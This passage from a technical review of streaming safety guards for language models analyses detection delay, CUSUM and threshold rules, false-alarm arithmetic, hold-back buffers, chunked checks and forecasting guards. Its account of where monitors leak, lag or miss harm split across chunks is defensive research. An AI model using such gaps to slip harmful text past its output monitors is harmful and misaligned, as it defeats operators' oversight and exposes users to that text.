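The fastest detector's delay was about nine times the floor. Itkin splits this gap into two parts. One part arises because the recurrent network turns the 33 numbers into a single score, which provides only 0.78 nats per token of the estimated 3.5. At that rate, the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, or 4.5 times the floor.

The other part is a factor of about two, from 5.9 tokens to the observed 11.5. The formula fails here because neighbouring scores are so similar. The usual correction for this similarity predicts 126 tokens, which is far too many. It applies only to delays much longer than the stretch over which scores resemble one another, about 22 tokens here.

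Transforming the existing scores helped little. Multiplying them all by a constant has no effect, because the threshold has to change by the same factor. A more flexible transformation increased the evidence per token by 12 per cent. Itkin also had a model rewrite each answer five times and measured how much the rewrites contradicted the original. By one estimate this added 0.83 nats of evidence, but the retrained detector was no faster.

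Itkin explains these failures by arguing that hallucination mostly changes how widely the 33 numbers vary and hardly moves their averages, while a rule that adds up scores works best when the average moves. The shift in averages amounts to only 0.40 nats in the original 33 numbers. Itkin therefore suggests looking for signals whose average moves, possibly in the model's internal activations, which probes already use.

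The study also measures how much of the reduction in delay comes from judging each token better and how much from adding up evidence across tokens. The fastest detector was 19.3 tokens faster than the linear classifier. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees saved 12.9 of those tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees saved another 4.5. The recurrent network saved the last 1.9, which could be due to chance.

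These results come from one collection of answers, and the exact delays may not carry over to harmful text. Instructions for a burglary differ from most ordinary text more than a made-up date differs from a real one. Zibakhsh and colleagues' guard had a median delay of only five tokens on the harmful answers it caught.

### Decision rules and what they cost

Most streaming guards use simpler rules than CUSUM. To compare them, suppose a better guard gives a high score to half of all harmful tokens but only one in 1,000 harmless tokens, independently for each token. The table shows how different rules would perform with these scores when harmless answers are 500 tokens long.

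| Rule for raising the alarm | Fewest harmful tokens needed | Average harmful tokens up to the alarm | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high score | 1 | 2 | 39% |
| Three high scores anywhere | 3 | 6 | 1.4% |
| Two high scores in a row | 2 | 6 | 0.05% |
| Three high scores in a row | 3 | 14 | Under 0.0001% |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 10 | 2 | About 4 | 0.2% |

CUSUM does well here because it tolerates short gaps between high scores. A high score adds 6.2 to the total and a low score subtracts 0.7, so two high scores trigger the alarm only if three or fewer low scores separate them.

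**Single threshold and running maximum.** A single threshold, which statisticians call a Shewhart chart, adds no waiting time. According to Xie and colleagues, it gives the best chance of catching a change at its first observation for a given rate of false alarms. It suits harm that a single word reveals. But it ignores earlier scores, so ten moderately suspicious tokens in a row count for no more than one.

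Some guards compare the highest score so far with the threshold. This running maximum triggers at the same token as a threshold applied to each score separately, because the maximum first reaches the threshold when a single score does. SingProbe's published rule works this way, flagging an answer as soon as any token's score reaches 0.5. Because the running maximum never falls, one false spike early in a long answer is enough to flag the whole answer.

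Li and colleagues' rule, Delay-k, stops an answer once k harmful tokens have been counted. They chose k between 1 and 10 by testing each value on separate validation data. In the harmful answers in their training data, 46.0 per cent of sentences and 32.8 per cent of words are labelled harmful. If harmful and harmless sentences have similar lengths, about seven in ten words in a harmful sentence are labelled harmful. A monitor that reproduced these labels would then need about 14 words from harmful sentences to count ten harmful ones.

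The count never goes down, so false alarms become more likely as answers get longer. In the comparison above, a rule that stops the model after three high scores anywhere in an answer would stop 1.4 per cent of harmless 500-token answers but 32 per cent of harmless 2,000-token answers. CUSUM avoids most of this increase because its total returns to zero between isolated high scores.

Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule, which requires two high scores in a row, delays the stop by at least one token, and by more if the guard gives high scores to only some of the harmful tokens. The rule reduces false alarms less in practice than in the table because false high scores tend to cluster. If a high score in harmless text had an even chance of being followed by another, and high scores overall remained as rare as before, the rule would stop about 12 per cent of harmless answers instead of 0.05 per cent.

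**Two arms.** HaloGuard 2.0 combines a very high threshold for one token with a lower one for two tokens in a row. The first part is meant for answers that comply immediately, and the second for gradual drift. Because either part can cause a false alarm, each threshold has to be stricter than it would be alone. Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds on the same six benchmarks they used for their main results. This could have made the results look too good, but when they chose the thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, the average F1 score fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.)

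At these thresholds the guard stopped 14.3 per cent of the harmless answers and missed 19.5 per cent of the harmful ones. Many of the harmless answers in these benchmarks deal with sensitive subjects, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole conversation flagged as harmful. They average log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. In live use they switch to an exponential moving average, which AERIC also uses. It requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

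One test compared probes trained with smoothing, with a loss function that penalizes confident false alarms, with both, and with neither. It used about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. Each probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe with neither change let through the most attacks, either change alone reduced the number, and the probe with both let through the fewest. The test did not measure detection delay.

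Smoothing can delay detection substantially. Suppose the log-odds jump from −4 to +4 when harmful text begins, and the threshold is +2. Without smoothing, the guard fires on the first harmful token. A 16-token average reaches the threshold only at the twelfth, because it still includes earlier harmless scores. If the log-odds jump to +12 instead, the average reaches the threshold at the sixth harmful token. Smoothing also reduces false alarms. If a single harmless token scores +4, the average rises only to −3.5 and the guard doesn't fire.

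**CUSUM across a conversation.** *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect attacks that build up over several turns, each of which may look harmless. It converts the risk of each turn into log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds up the results. The average step in a harmless conversation is therefore zero, so the total has no tendency to fall, and chance alone can push it up over a long conversation. Itkin instead subtracts the midpoint between the averages for faithful and hallucinated text, which makes the total fall during faithful text.

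### Short harmful answers

The multilingual version of HaloGuard fires only after three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it cannot stop a harmful answer of one or two tokens, however high the scores are. Lenin and colleagues list this among its limitations.

CUSUM can have the same problem. In the first example, a high score adds only 1.61, so a threshold of 9.21 requires at least six harmful tokens. A lower threshold would catch shorter answers but raise more false alarms.

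A more informative score can solve the problem for some kinds of harm. Suppose a slur makes up one token in 100 in abusive answers and one in a million in harmless text. It is 10,000 times as likely in abusive answers, so a single occurrence provides 9.21 nats of evidence, enough to reach the threshold. A guard that reports only "high" or "low" would lose this information. A single-token arm with a very high threshold, as in HaloGuard, keeps some of it.

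The one-word answer "Yes" to the stalker's question is harder to catch, because "Yes" is among the most common words in harmless text and provides almost no evidence of harm by itself. The guard has to get that evidence from the request, without also stopping the refusal "No, I can't help with that."

### From tokens to answers

Developers may state a false-alarm rate per token or per answer, and the two differ enormously. As in the earlier calculation for independent false alarms, a rate of p per token stops the following share of harmless answers with L tokens:

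1 − (1 − p)^L.

With g = 1,000, the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent per token, and the guard stops 39 per cent of harmless 500-token answers. It would therefore be useless in most chatbots, despite its floor of only 14 tokens. Raising g to 10,000 raises the floor to 18 tokens, and the guard still stops about 5 per cent of harmless answers of that length.

To stop only 1 per cent of harmless responses, the guard must average no more than one false alarm in about 50,000 tokens. That raises the minimum detection delay to about 22 tokens when D is 0.5. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic. Stopping harmless responses at that rate would allow only one false alarm in about a million tokens and raise the minimum delay to about 28 tokens.

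In theory, making false alarms very rare delays detection by only a few more tokens. In practice, a stricter false-alarm budget can make a safeguard miss many more harmful answers. ToRA's detection rate fell from 83.6 to 59.5 per cent when the budget was tightened from 5 to 1 per cent. ToRA fires on a single score, so waiting longer does not help if no score in a harmful answer is high enough, whereas a rule that adds up evidence could still reach its threshold.

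The share of harmless answers stopped also depends on their length. A threshold that stops 1 per cent of harmless 500-token answers would stop about 0.2 per cent of 100-token answers and 3.9 per cent of 2,000-token answers. A developer who sets the threshold using short test answers may therefore get far more false alarms than planned once users ask for long ones.

A guard stops fewer harmless answers when false scores are clustered. If they come in bursts of ten, a rate of 0.1 per cent of tokens amounts to one burst in 10,000 tokens, and a single-threshold guard stops about 5 per cent of harmless 500-token answers instead of 39 per cent. The formula gives a rough check, but only a test on whole answers of realistic length gives the actual rate of false stops.

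### When harmful answers are rare

At its stricter budget, ToRA catches 59.5 per cent of harmful answers and stops 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, a million answers would include 100 harmful ones, and ToRA would stop about 60 of them. It would also stop 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless answers, or about 168 for each harmful one it stops.

This is hard to see in published precision figures because test sets contain so many harmful answers. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The largest monitor from Li and colleagues has a precision of 97.1 per cent on a test set in which about 44 per cent of answers are harmful. It misses 2.8 per cent of harmful answers and stops 2.3 per cent of harmless ones. If only one answer in 10,000 were harmful, those rates would mean about 235 harmless answers stopped for each harmful one, and the precision would drop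 to 0.4 per cent.

The ratio depends heavily on how much of the traffic is harmful. If one answer in 100 were harmful, as might happen in a service that attracts abuse, the guard in the first calculation would stop fewer than two harmless answers for each harmful one. An operator can rarely know the true share, because measuring it requires looking for harmful answers that the guard missed.

A second check can remove many false alarms. In the production system from Cunningham and colleagues, the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 conversations that the probe sent to it. The probe can therefore use a lower threshold than a guard that decides alone. But the second check takes time, and a product that keeps showing text during the check may leak more harmful text.

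An operator might accept 168 interrupted answers to stop one that gives detailed weapons instructions, but probably not to stop one that contains a mild insult. Li and colleagues recommend a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service, where interruptions annoy users. An operator could also set a different threshold for each kind of harm, but each would add false alarms. Ten separate detectors that each stop 0.1 per cent of harmless answers would together stop up to 1 per cent.

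## Holding text back before it is shown

A detection delay causes leakage only if the reader receives the harmful text before the alarm takes effect, so showing text slightly later can reduce leakage even without a faster guard. A product can release an answer in four ways. It can show each token as soon as it is generated and withdraw the text after an alarm, check each token before releasing it, keep the latest tokens in a hold-back buffer, or hold the whole answer until the check is complete.

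Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second. The last 200 tokens are harmful, and the guard fires on the tenth of them, token 310. The guard takes at most 20 milliseconds per token, so it keeps pace with the model.

| Way of releasing text | Wait for the first word | Harmful tokens leaked | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show at once | None | 10 or 11 | Live text that stops mid-sentence and may then disappear |
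| Check each token first | Up to 0.02 seconds | 9 | Live text that stops mid-sentence |
| 20-token buffer | About 0.4 seconds | 0 | Live text that stops ten tokens before the harmful part |
| Hold the whole answer | At least 10 seconds | 0 | A blank space, then the full answer or a refusal |

If the guard never fires, the reader gets all 200 harmful tokens in each case.

### Showing text at once

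tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a post on a software blog, calls the first method "stream-then-regret" and describes it as the common default. The defaults of large vendors are more mixed. AWS holds each chunk until it has passed the check, and Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default mode for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud that also filters text before display. OpenAI holds the whole answer by default in its guardrails toolkit. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* introduces a similar toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, which holds the whole answer until a developer turns streaming on. Its default streaming settings then show text before checking it.

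Vendors that offer immediate display usually attach a warning. When Microsoft (2023) introduced a filter that runs in the background, it told customers that the filter's signal would arrive late and that some harmful text might get through. At first, only customers with approved uses could turn it on. OpenAI recommends its toolkit's streaming mode for low-risk uses where speed matters, and warns that violating content may appear briefly. A slower check leaves that content visible for longer. At 50 tokens per second, a check that takes half a second lets out another 25 tokens.

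A check that starts only when the answer is complete causes the longest delay. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* describes such a check in software that passes requests between applications and models. Portkey collects the streamed answer, checks it after the stream ends and sends the result as one more piece of data. Even a perfect check cannot prevent leakage, because the whole answer has already been sent. The customer's application must decide what to do with the result.

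Removing text that has already been shown also depends on the customer's application. NVIDIA's toolkit responds to an alarm by sending an error message in the stream, and the application has to act on any objectionable text it has already displayed. Microsoft recommends its default mode to customers whose applications cannot remove text after displaying it.

An application that does remove the text may keep an ordinary reader from seeing most of the harmful part, because models write much faster than people read. In the example above, the alarm comes about 6 seconds after the first word. Someone who reads four words per second has read about 25 words by then and would not reach the harmful part for nearly another minute. Removal works less well if the reader is watching the newest line, where they can notice a slur or a graphic phrase immediately, and it doesn't work at all against someone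 who saves the stream.

### Holding the whole answer

If a product holds back the whole answer until the guard has checked it, no harmful text escapes when the guard blocks the answer, but the reader has to wait for the model to finish. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small test with 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. With streaming off, the first token took 3.68 seconds on average, ranging from 0.4 to 7.4 seconds. With streaming on, it took 0.55 seconds on average, but NVIDIA ran that test with the default settings, which show text to the reader before the guard checks it.

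Some products hold the answer until it is complete, even when the developer has asked for a stream. The security company F5 warns customers that a streaming request through its scanning service returns one complete response. The delay may be acceptable for a program that processes the answer automatically, but a person waiting for a long answer sees nothing for ten seconds or more.

### What a buffer does

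A hold-back buffer is a compromise between immediate display and holding the whole answer. The product always keeps the latest B tokens from the reader and releases the oldest of them each time a new one passes the check. If the model writes v tokens per second,

wait for the first word ≈ B ÷ v.

At 50 tokens per second, a 20-token buffer delays the first word by 0.4 seconds. After that, the text arrives at its usual speed, as long as the guard checks tokens as fast as the model generates them. The answer finishes at almost the same time as it would without a buffer, because the product can release the last 20 tokens together once they pass the check.

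The same buffer causes a longer wait with a slower model. At 10 tokens per second the first word would come two seconds late, and at 200 tokens per second a tenth of a second late. An operator should therefore choose the buffer size in tokens, because that determines the leakage, and then check the wait at the service's speed when it is busy.

By the leakage formula, a 20-token buffer prevents all leakage if the guard fires by the twentieth harmful token and the stream stops at once. If the guard fires on the thirtieth, ten harmful tokens leak. The buffer also hides any answer shorter than 20 tokens until it is complete, so the guard can check the whole answer before the reader sees any of it. In the stalker example, the guard would score the one-word answer "Yes" before the reader saw it, but would still have to classify it as harmful to block it.

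The end of a longer answer needs similar care. If harm begins five tokens before the end, the guard can check only five harmful tokens before the product shows the remaining buffered text. A slower, more accurate check of the complete answer could run first, while the last 20 tokens are still hidden. The reader would wait perhaps half a second for the last line.

### Choosing the size

To choose a buffer size, an operator needs the whole distribution of detection delays at the threshold the product will use, because a buffer that matches the median delay still lets users see some harmful text in about half of the answers the safeguard catches.

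Suppose a tester runs a guard on 100 answers, each with 200 harmful tokens. The guard fires on the fifth harmful token in 45 answers, the tenth in 20, the twentieth in 10, the fortieth in 6 and the hundredth in 4. It misses the other 15. At 50 tokens per second, different buffers give these results:

| Buffer | Wait | Answers with no leakage | Mean leakage, caught answers | Mean leakage, all answers |
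|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 14.9 tokens | 42.7 tokens |
| 5 tokens | 0.1 s | 45% | 9.9 | 38.4 |
| 10 tokens | 0.2 s | 65% | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| 20 tokens | 0.4 s | 75% | 5.2 | 34.4 |
| 40 tokens | 0.8 s | 81% | 2.8 | 32.4 |
| 100 tokens | 2 s | 85% | 0 | 30.0 |

A 20-token buffer keeps all harmful text from the reader in three quarters of the answers. Extending the buffer to 100 tokens raises that share by only ten percentage points and makes the reader wait 1.6 seconds longer. Even then, an average of 30 harmful tokens per answer still reaches the reader, all from the 15 answers the safeguard misses. In this example, a 20-token buffer would do a lot for readers who might be upset by a single harmful sentence but much less to reduce the total amount of harmful text released.

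Published tests rarely give enough detail for this calculation. Zibakhsh and colleagues report a median delay of 5 tokens for ToRA, so a six-token buffer would fully protect at least half of the answers ToRA caught. The median doesn't show how large a buffer the tenth with the longest delays would need.

*SentGuard*'s results allow a rougher estimate, with the buffer measured in sentences or clauses. On WildGuardTest, *SentGuard* reports that its guard caught 83.5 per cent of harmful answers by the first sentence or clause, 88.7 per cent by the second, 92.6 per cent by the fourth and 94.4 per cent by the sixth. If the harm always began in the first sentence, buffers of one, two, four and six sentences would prevent leakage in those same shares of harmful answers. At ten tokens per sentence, going from one sentence to two would add 0.2 seconds of delay and prevent leakage in another 5 per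 cent of harmful answers. Going from four to six would add 0.4 seconds and prevent leakage in less than 2 per cent more.

A buffer can make a better decision rule practical, although it cannot catch harmful text that the rule misses. A rule that adds up evidence over several tokens takes longer to act, but the extra delay causes no leakage if the buffer covers it. In the earlier CUSUM example, stopping only 1 per cent of harmless 500-token answers required a minimum average delay of about 22 tokens. A buffer of that size would delay the text by 0.44 seconds, but many individual detection delays would be longer than the average and so exceed the buffer.

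The operator can also use the time to check a fast probe's alarms: the product can freeze the display, run a slower guard and resume if the guard finds no harm. Only readers of flagged answers would notice the pause. If the probe flagged conversations at the same rate as in the Anthropic trial that Cunningham and colleagues describe, 5.5 per cent of them would pause. The freeze does not retract text already shown, so a small buffer is still useful to hold back the tokens generated between the onset of harmful text and the alarm.

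### Checking in chunks

Many products check text in chunks instead of token by token. By default, NVIDIA's toolkit collects 200 tokens before each check and carries over 50 tokens of earlier text as context. It also offers chunks of 128 tokens for speed and up to 256 for checks that need more context, such as those for made-up statements.

If text is displayed immediately and checked in 200-token chunks, an answer that is harmful from its first token exposes the reader to 200 harmful tokens before the first check starts. If the harm begins at a random point in the first chunk, the average is about 100 tokens. A half-second check would add another 25 in either case. These figures assume the guard recognises the harm the first time it checks the text. NVIDIA also claims in its guide that chunk-by-chunk checks keep partial answers from exposing unsafe content, but that can be true only if the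 product withholds each chunk until it has been checked.

Releasing each chunk only after checking it prevents this leakage but delays the first word. At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token chunk takes four seconds to fill, about as long as readers waited for complete answers in NVIDIA's test. A 128-token chunk takes 2.6 seconds. For short answers, checking chunks of this size before release therefore saves little time over holding the whole answer.

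Checking text in chunks can also miss harm that is spread out. An answer might name a woman's employer in one paragraph and the time she leaves work several paragraphs later. A check with only 50 tokens of earlier context may never cover both facts at once. NVIDIA warns that smaller chunks increase the risk of missing violations that cross a chunk boundary. A guard that keeps the whole prefix in memory avoids this problem at any chunk size.

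Holding text back also makes the display less smooth. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for software developers, covers complaints that text from Microsoft's service arrives slowly and "in big chunks". One fix that users reported was to switch to the background filter, which makes the display smoother but gives up the protection, because text appears before it is checked. An application could instead release each approved chunk word by word while the next one fills, so the reader would see steady text after the initial wait.

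SentGuard's chunks are much smaller, at about ten tokens each. While the guard checks one chunk, the model writes the next into a hidden buffer, and the reader sees only chunks that have passed. At 50 tokens per second, the first chunk takes 0.2 seconds to write and 0.036 seconds to check. But the buffer holds only one chunk, so if the guard detects the harm one chunk late, the reader has already received the first harmful chunk.

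Checking each chunk while the model writes the next one avoids most of the delay. SentGuard replayed stored answers that averaged 16 chunks each. Stopping the model for every check added 576 milliseconds per answer. With overlap, the added time was 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finished before the next chunk was ready. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes about 31 milliseconds to write, slightly less than a check, so the added time rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The replay used the average time per check, so occasional slow checks on a busy server could cause longer pauses.

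### Scoring every few tokens

A guard can also save computation by scoring the text only at intervals. PGuard, a guard from Alibaba that uses the chatbot's own activations, can score every tenth token. If harm becomes recognisable just after a score, the guard can't detect it for another nine tokens, or 0.18 seconds at 50 tokens per second. A buffer has to be nine tokens larger to cover this worst case.

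*PGuard* treats this wait of up to nine tokens as acceptable for harm that develops over phrases and passages. The wait is harder to accept for a slur or a house number when the product shows text at once, since nine tokens are more than ToRA's median delay. Skipping the scores in between also recovered only 0.3 to 2.4 per cent of the model's output speed in tests on three models with 9 billion to 122 billion parameters. *PGuard* reports that, of the unsafe answers its guard caught, 86.3 per cent were first flagged within the first tenth of the text. That analysis used a score at every token, however, and scoring every tenth token would delay some of these alarms.

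Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, measured how running a probe less often affects its accuracy. Their probe reads activations from one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model and decides by itself when to stop the answer. Running it at every second token instead of every token changed the F1 score by no more than one point on three test sets. At every fifth token, F1 fell by 3 to 6 points, and they advise against intervals of ten or more tokens. At every hundredth token, the probe caught only 19 to 27 per cent of unsafe answers because it skipped many short harmful passages.

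PGuard may tolerate longer intervals between scores because two of its three versions update a running memory at every token, including tokens they don't score. A harmful phrase between two scores can therefore still affect the next one. This explanation is uncertain because the two groups used different models and tests.

### What checking every token costs

Holding text back is practical only if the guard can check it quickly and with little compute. The measurements in the table come from several tests that used different hardware and definitions of added time, so only figures from the same test are directly comparable.

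| Guard | Model it watched | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| SingProbe, a probe | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.6% per token |
| ToRA | 0.6 billion | 3.5% per token |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 85.9% per token |
| PGuard | 9 to 122 billion | At most 3.1% per token |
| Li and Xue's probe | 8 billion | About 0.1 ms per answer |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 8 billion | 40 to 54 ms per answer |
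| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion, on finished answers | 8 billion | 450 to 600 ms per answer |

Zibakhsh and colleagues ran the first three guards on the same graphics processor as the model. The model wrote 336 tokens per second alone, 331 with SingProbe, 325 with ToRA and 181 with the separate guard. A reader would hardly notice the slowdown, since even 181 tokens per second is far faster than anyone reads. But the separate guard would raise the operator's bill, because each answer occupies the processor for almost twice as long.

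The 85.9 per cent figure comes from pairing a model with a guard of equal size. A commercial chatbot is usually far larger than its guard, so the relative overhead would be much lower. Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also tested only one user at a time. ToRA relies on computing capacity that is idle when there is only one user, so its advantage may shrink on a server that handles many users at once.

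A slower check can leak less than a faster one if it misses fewer unsafe answers. Li and Xue tested their probe on 1,000 BeaverTails answers with human labels. At its default threshold, it caught 35 per cent of the unsafe answers. After they adjusted the threshold for this test, it caught 79 per cent and reached an F1 score of 79.5, compared with about 85 for the two Qwen3Guard models. At 50 tokens per second, the streaming guard's extra 54 milliseconds let through fewer than three more tokens. If the harmful part of an answer has 200 tokens, each percentage point added to the miss rate adds two tokens to the mean leak, so a slower guard would make up for its delay if its miss rate were 1.5 percentage points lower.

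The 0.1-millisecond figure presumably covers only the wait that remains at the end of the answer. Li and Xue give an upper limit of 0.6 milliseconds for a single run of the probe, which would add up to 0.3 seconds over 500 tokens if the model waited for every run.

### When a slow guard leaks text

Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream when it monitors 64 answers at once. The guard scores one token from each answer in a single step of 23.7 milliseconds, and 0.37 is each token's share of that processor time. Each score still takes the full 23.7 milliseconds to produce. Monitoring a single answer reduces the step only to 22.2 milliseconds.

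The guard works on one token while the model writes the next, so Lenin and colleagues point out that it adds waiting time only if its step takes longer than the model's. At 40 tokens per second the model needs 25 milliseconds per token, and the guard keeps up. At 50 tokens per second the model needs only 20 milliseconds, and the guard falls a little further behind with every token. If g is the guard's time per token in seconds, v the model's speed in tokens per second, and a the position of the alarm, the model writes about

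c = a × (g × v − 1)

further tokens before the guard has scored token a. Here c is 18.5 per cent of a. The guard is already 20 tokens behind when it scores token 108.

In the example at the start of this section, the guard would score token 310 when the model had written about 367 tokens. A product that shows text immediately would leak 67 harmful tokens instead of 10 or 11. A 20-token buffer would still leak 47 if the product released each token after a fixed time, because the guard would lag by more than 20 tokens.

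If the product releases text only after the guard has approved it, the guard's lag lets no additional harmful text out. But the reader receives text at the guard's speed of about 42 tokens per second, so the 500-token answer takes almost 12 seconds instead of 10.

The operator can also help the guard catch up by having it score several waiting tokens at once. HaloGuard's step takes only 6.7 per cent longer for 64 answers than for one, because most of that time is spent starting the computation. Scoring two waiting tokens of the same answer in one step would therefore probably take little longer than scoring one, and the backlog would stay short. Lenin and colleagues also expect a standard optimisation that they did not apply to make the step substantially faster when the guard monitors a single answer.

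Even a fast guard can stall when a server is overloaded or a connection fails. If the product releases text on a timer, the reader receives unchecked text for as long as the fault lasts. A 20-token buffer would run out after 0.4 seconds. If the guard must approve text before its release, the stream freezes until the guard responds.

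## Acting before the harmful text appears

A hold-back buffer gives a guard time to examine harmful text before the reader receives it. Some guards try to raise the alarm even earlier, by estimating whether the finished answer will be harmful rather than whether the prefix already is. If the alarm comes before the harmful text begins, none of it reaches the reader, even in a product that shows every token immediately.

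Kavumba and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". The prefix contains no instructions yet, so a guard trained to find the first harmful text may classify it as safe. A forecasting guard should give it a high score if most of the likely continuations are harmful. Forecasting introduces a new kind of uncertainty, because the score depends on text that the model has not written and may never write.

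### What the guards learn to predict

In Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system, Sharma and colleagues gave every prefix the label of the whole answer. The label y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For each answer, training minimises

loss = λ × next-token loss + sum over all prefixes of BCE(y, p),

where p is the guard's score for a prefix. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log(p) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The next-token loss is the usual training objective of a language model, added here with weight λ to limit overfitting. Because every prefix adds a term, a guard that recognises a harmful answer at token 20 has a lower loss than one that recognises it at token 200.

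The score p can be the guard's output at the latest token or its highest output so far. The highest output matches real use better because the system cannot undo a decision to stop. But training on the highest output is unstable because only the highest-scoring token gets corrected. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the latest output and shift gradually to the highest, finishing the shift three quarters of the way through training.

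Scoring each prefix by the highest output so far, instead of the latest output, strongly discourages even one early false alarm during training. Suppose a guard gives token 10 of a harmless 500-token answer a score of 0.9 and every other token a score near zero. The mistake adds 2.3 to the loss once if the latest output is used, but about 1,130 if the highest is used, because the score stays at 0.9 for 491 prefixes.

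The first version of the system refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version with the same subject coverage had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent. Sharma and colleagues attribute the improvement to more harmless training examples, more varied data and recalibrated thresholds, so training with this loss does not necessarily lead to a high false-alarm rate. Both figures also include refusals by the separate classifier that checks requests, so it is impossible to tell how many refusals came from forecasts about answers.

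StreamGuard, the guard from Kavumba and colleagues, learns the average over several continuations of each prefix, as described earlier:

target = (1 ÷ M) × sum of the judge's scores for M continuations.

The main version uses 16 continuations (M = 16), four from each of two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models. A version of Qwen3Guard scores the completed answers. Only the last token gets the label of the actual answer.

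Sixteen continuations are too few to measure a small risk. If one continuation in 100 turns harmful, a sample of 16 contains no harmful continuation 85 per cent of the time. The results also depend on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the guard flagged 93.8 per cent of the harmful answers on time and 5.2 per cent of the harmless XSTest answers. With only a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 85.9 and 4.4 per cent.

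StreamGuard's results are good, but they don't establish that forecasting makes alarms earlier. Its largest version reached an average F1 score of 81.9 on six test sets, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size. Their false-alarm rates on XSTest were nearly equal, at 4.5 and 4.6 per cent. StreamGuard also led in the timing test described earlier because it missed fewer answers. Of the answers each guard caught, both caught about 97 to 98 per cent on time. The two guards are also built on different language models, so the training target may not explain the whole difference in F1.

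*ProbGuard* (2026) defines risk as the probability that the chatbot's current state will lead to an unsafe full answer. The chatbot continues from that state several times, and the share of unsafe answers serves as the estimate. The guard learns to predict this share from the probabilities the chatbot assigns to possible next tokens. Its estimate therefore applies to one particular chatbot, whereas StreamGuard's applies to a mixture of models that may behave quite differently from the one it protects.

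*FreoStream* uses a forecast for the opposite purpose, to cancel alarms. An ordinary streaming guard scores each token. When it flags one, a second version of the same model writes a short summary of how the answer will probably continue, then reasons about the text so far and the summary together to judge whether the answer is unsafe. The system stops the answer only if both versions judge it unsafe, so it can let a sentence containing "how to overdose" continue if the answer seems to be about preventing overdoses.

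To train the second check, *FreoStream* cut answers off at random points and used GPT-4o to write the summaries and the reasoning. Another model compared each summary with the real continuation, and poor matches were discarded. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, with GPT-4o as the chatbot, the second check reduced the average rate of wrongful refusals from 28.71 to 7.20 per cent. The average success rate of four kinds of attack rose only from 12.03 to 12.51 per cent, and all the increase came from one kind of attack.

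However, the forecast can increase leakage because the chatbot keeps writing while the second check runs. If the first alarm was right and the chatbot writes 50 tokens per second, a half-second check lets about 25 more tokens reach the user, unless the product holds them back.

The table shows how the training targets differ for the earlier prefix "If you need to open a front door without the key, start by". In this hypothetical case, the answer in the training data goes on to advise a burglar, as do 4 of 16 continuations from other models and 1 of 50 from the protected chatbot.

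| Method | Training target for the prefix |
|---|---|
| Guard that looks for the first harmful text | 0, because nothing harmful has appeared |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 1, the label of the finished answer |
| StreamGuard | 0.25, the average over continuations from several models |
| ProbGuard | 0.02, the share for the protected chatbot |
| FreoStream's second check | A summary of the burglary advice, with the verdict "unsafe" |

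### What a score of 0.5 would mean

A forecast is calibrated if its scores match what happens, so that 30 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.3 turn out harmful. Calibration would limit false alarms directly. If a guard stops answers at a score of r and is calibrated at the moments when it stops them, at least a share r of the stopped answers would have become harmful. It would therefore stop at most

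(1 − r) ÷ r

harmless answers for each harmful one. At r = 0.5, that is one harmless answer per harmful one, whereas the earlier calculation for ToRA gave 168.

This limit applies only if the scores are calibrated for the operator's own traffic. Suppose a guard is calibrated on a test set in which half the answers are harmful, then used on traffic in which one in 10,000 is. If harmful and harmless answers otherwise look the same in both settings, a score of 0.5 on that traffic corresponds to a 0.01 per cent risk of harm, and an even chance of harm corresponds to a score of 0.9999. Few guards can separate scores that finely at the top of the scale.

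Calibration also doesn't ensure that a guard acts early, or even that it is useful. A guard that assigns every prefix the average risk of all traffic is perfectly calibrated but never stops anything.

### Judging the request instead of the answer

The request is often the best early evidence of whether an answer will be harmful. If a chatbot complies with nine out of ten harmful requests of a certain kind, a guard can predict harm quite well before the first word of the answer. But a guard that relies on the request adds little to a check on requests, and it also stops the tenth answer, which may be a refusal or a safe explanation.

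Training data can encourage this shortcut. Kavumba and colleagues note that in the data for StreamGuard, unsafe answers occur only after unsafe requests. A harmless request in that data therefore reliably indicates a harmless answer. The low false-alarm rate on XSTest is only partly reassuring, because XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A guard could avoid false alarms by classifying those requests correctly while making little use of the answers.

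The answer classifier from Sharma and colleagues cannot take this shortcut because it sees only the answer. For the same reason, it can't recognise text that is harmful only because of the request. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unintelligible on its own. Anthropic's later classifier judges the request and the answer together, so it has the missing context but could also take the shortcut.

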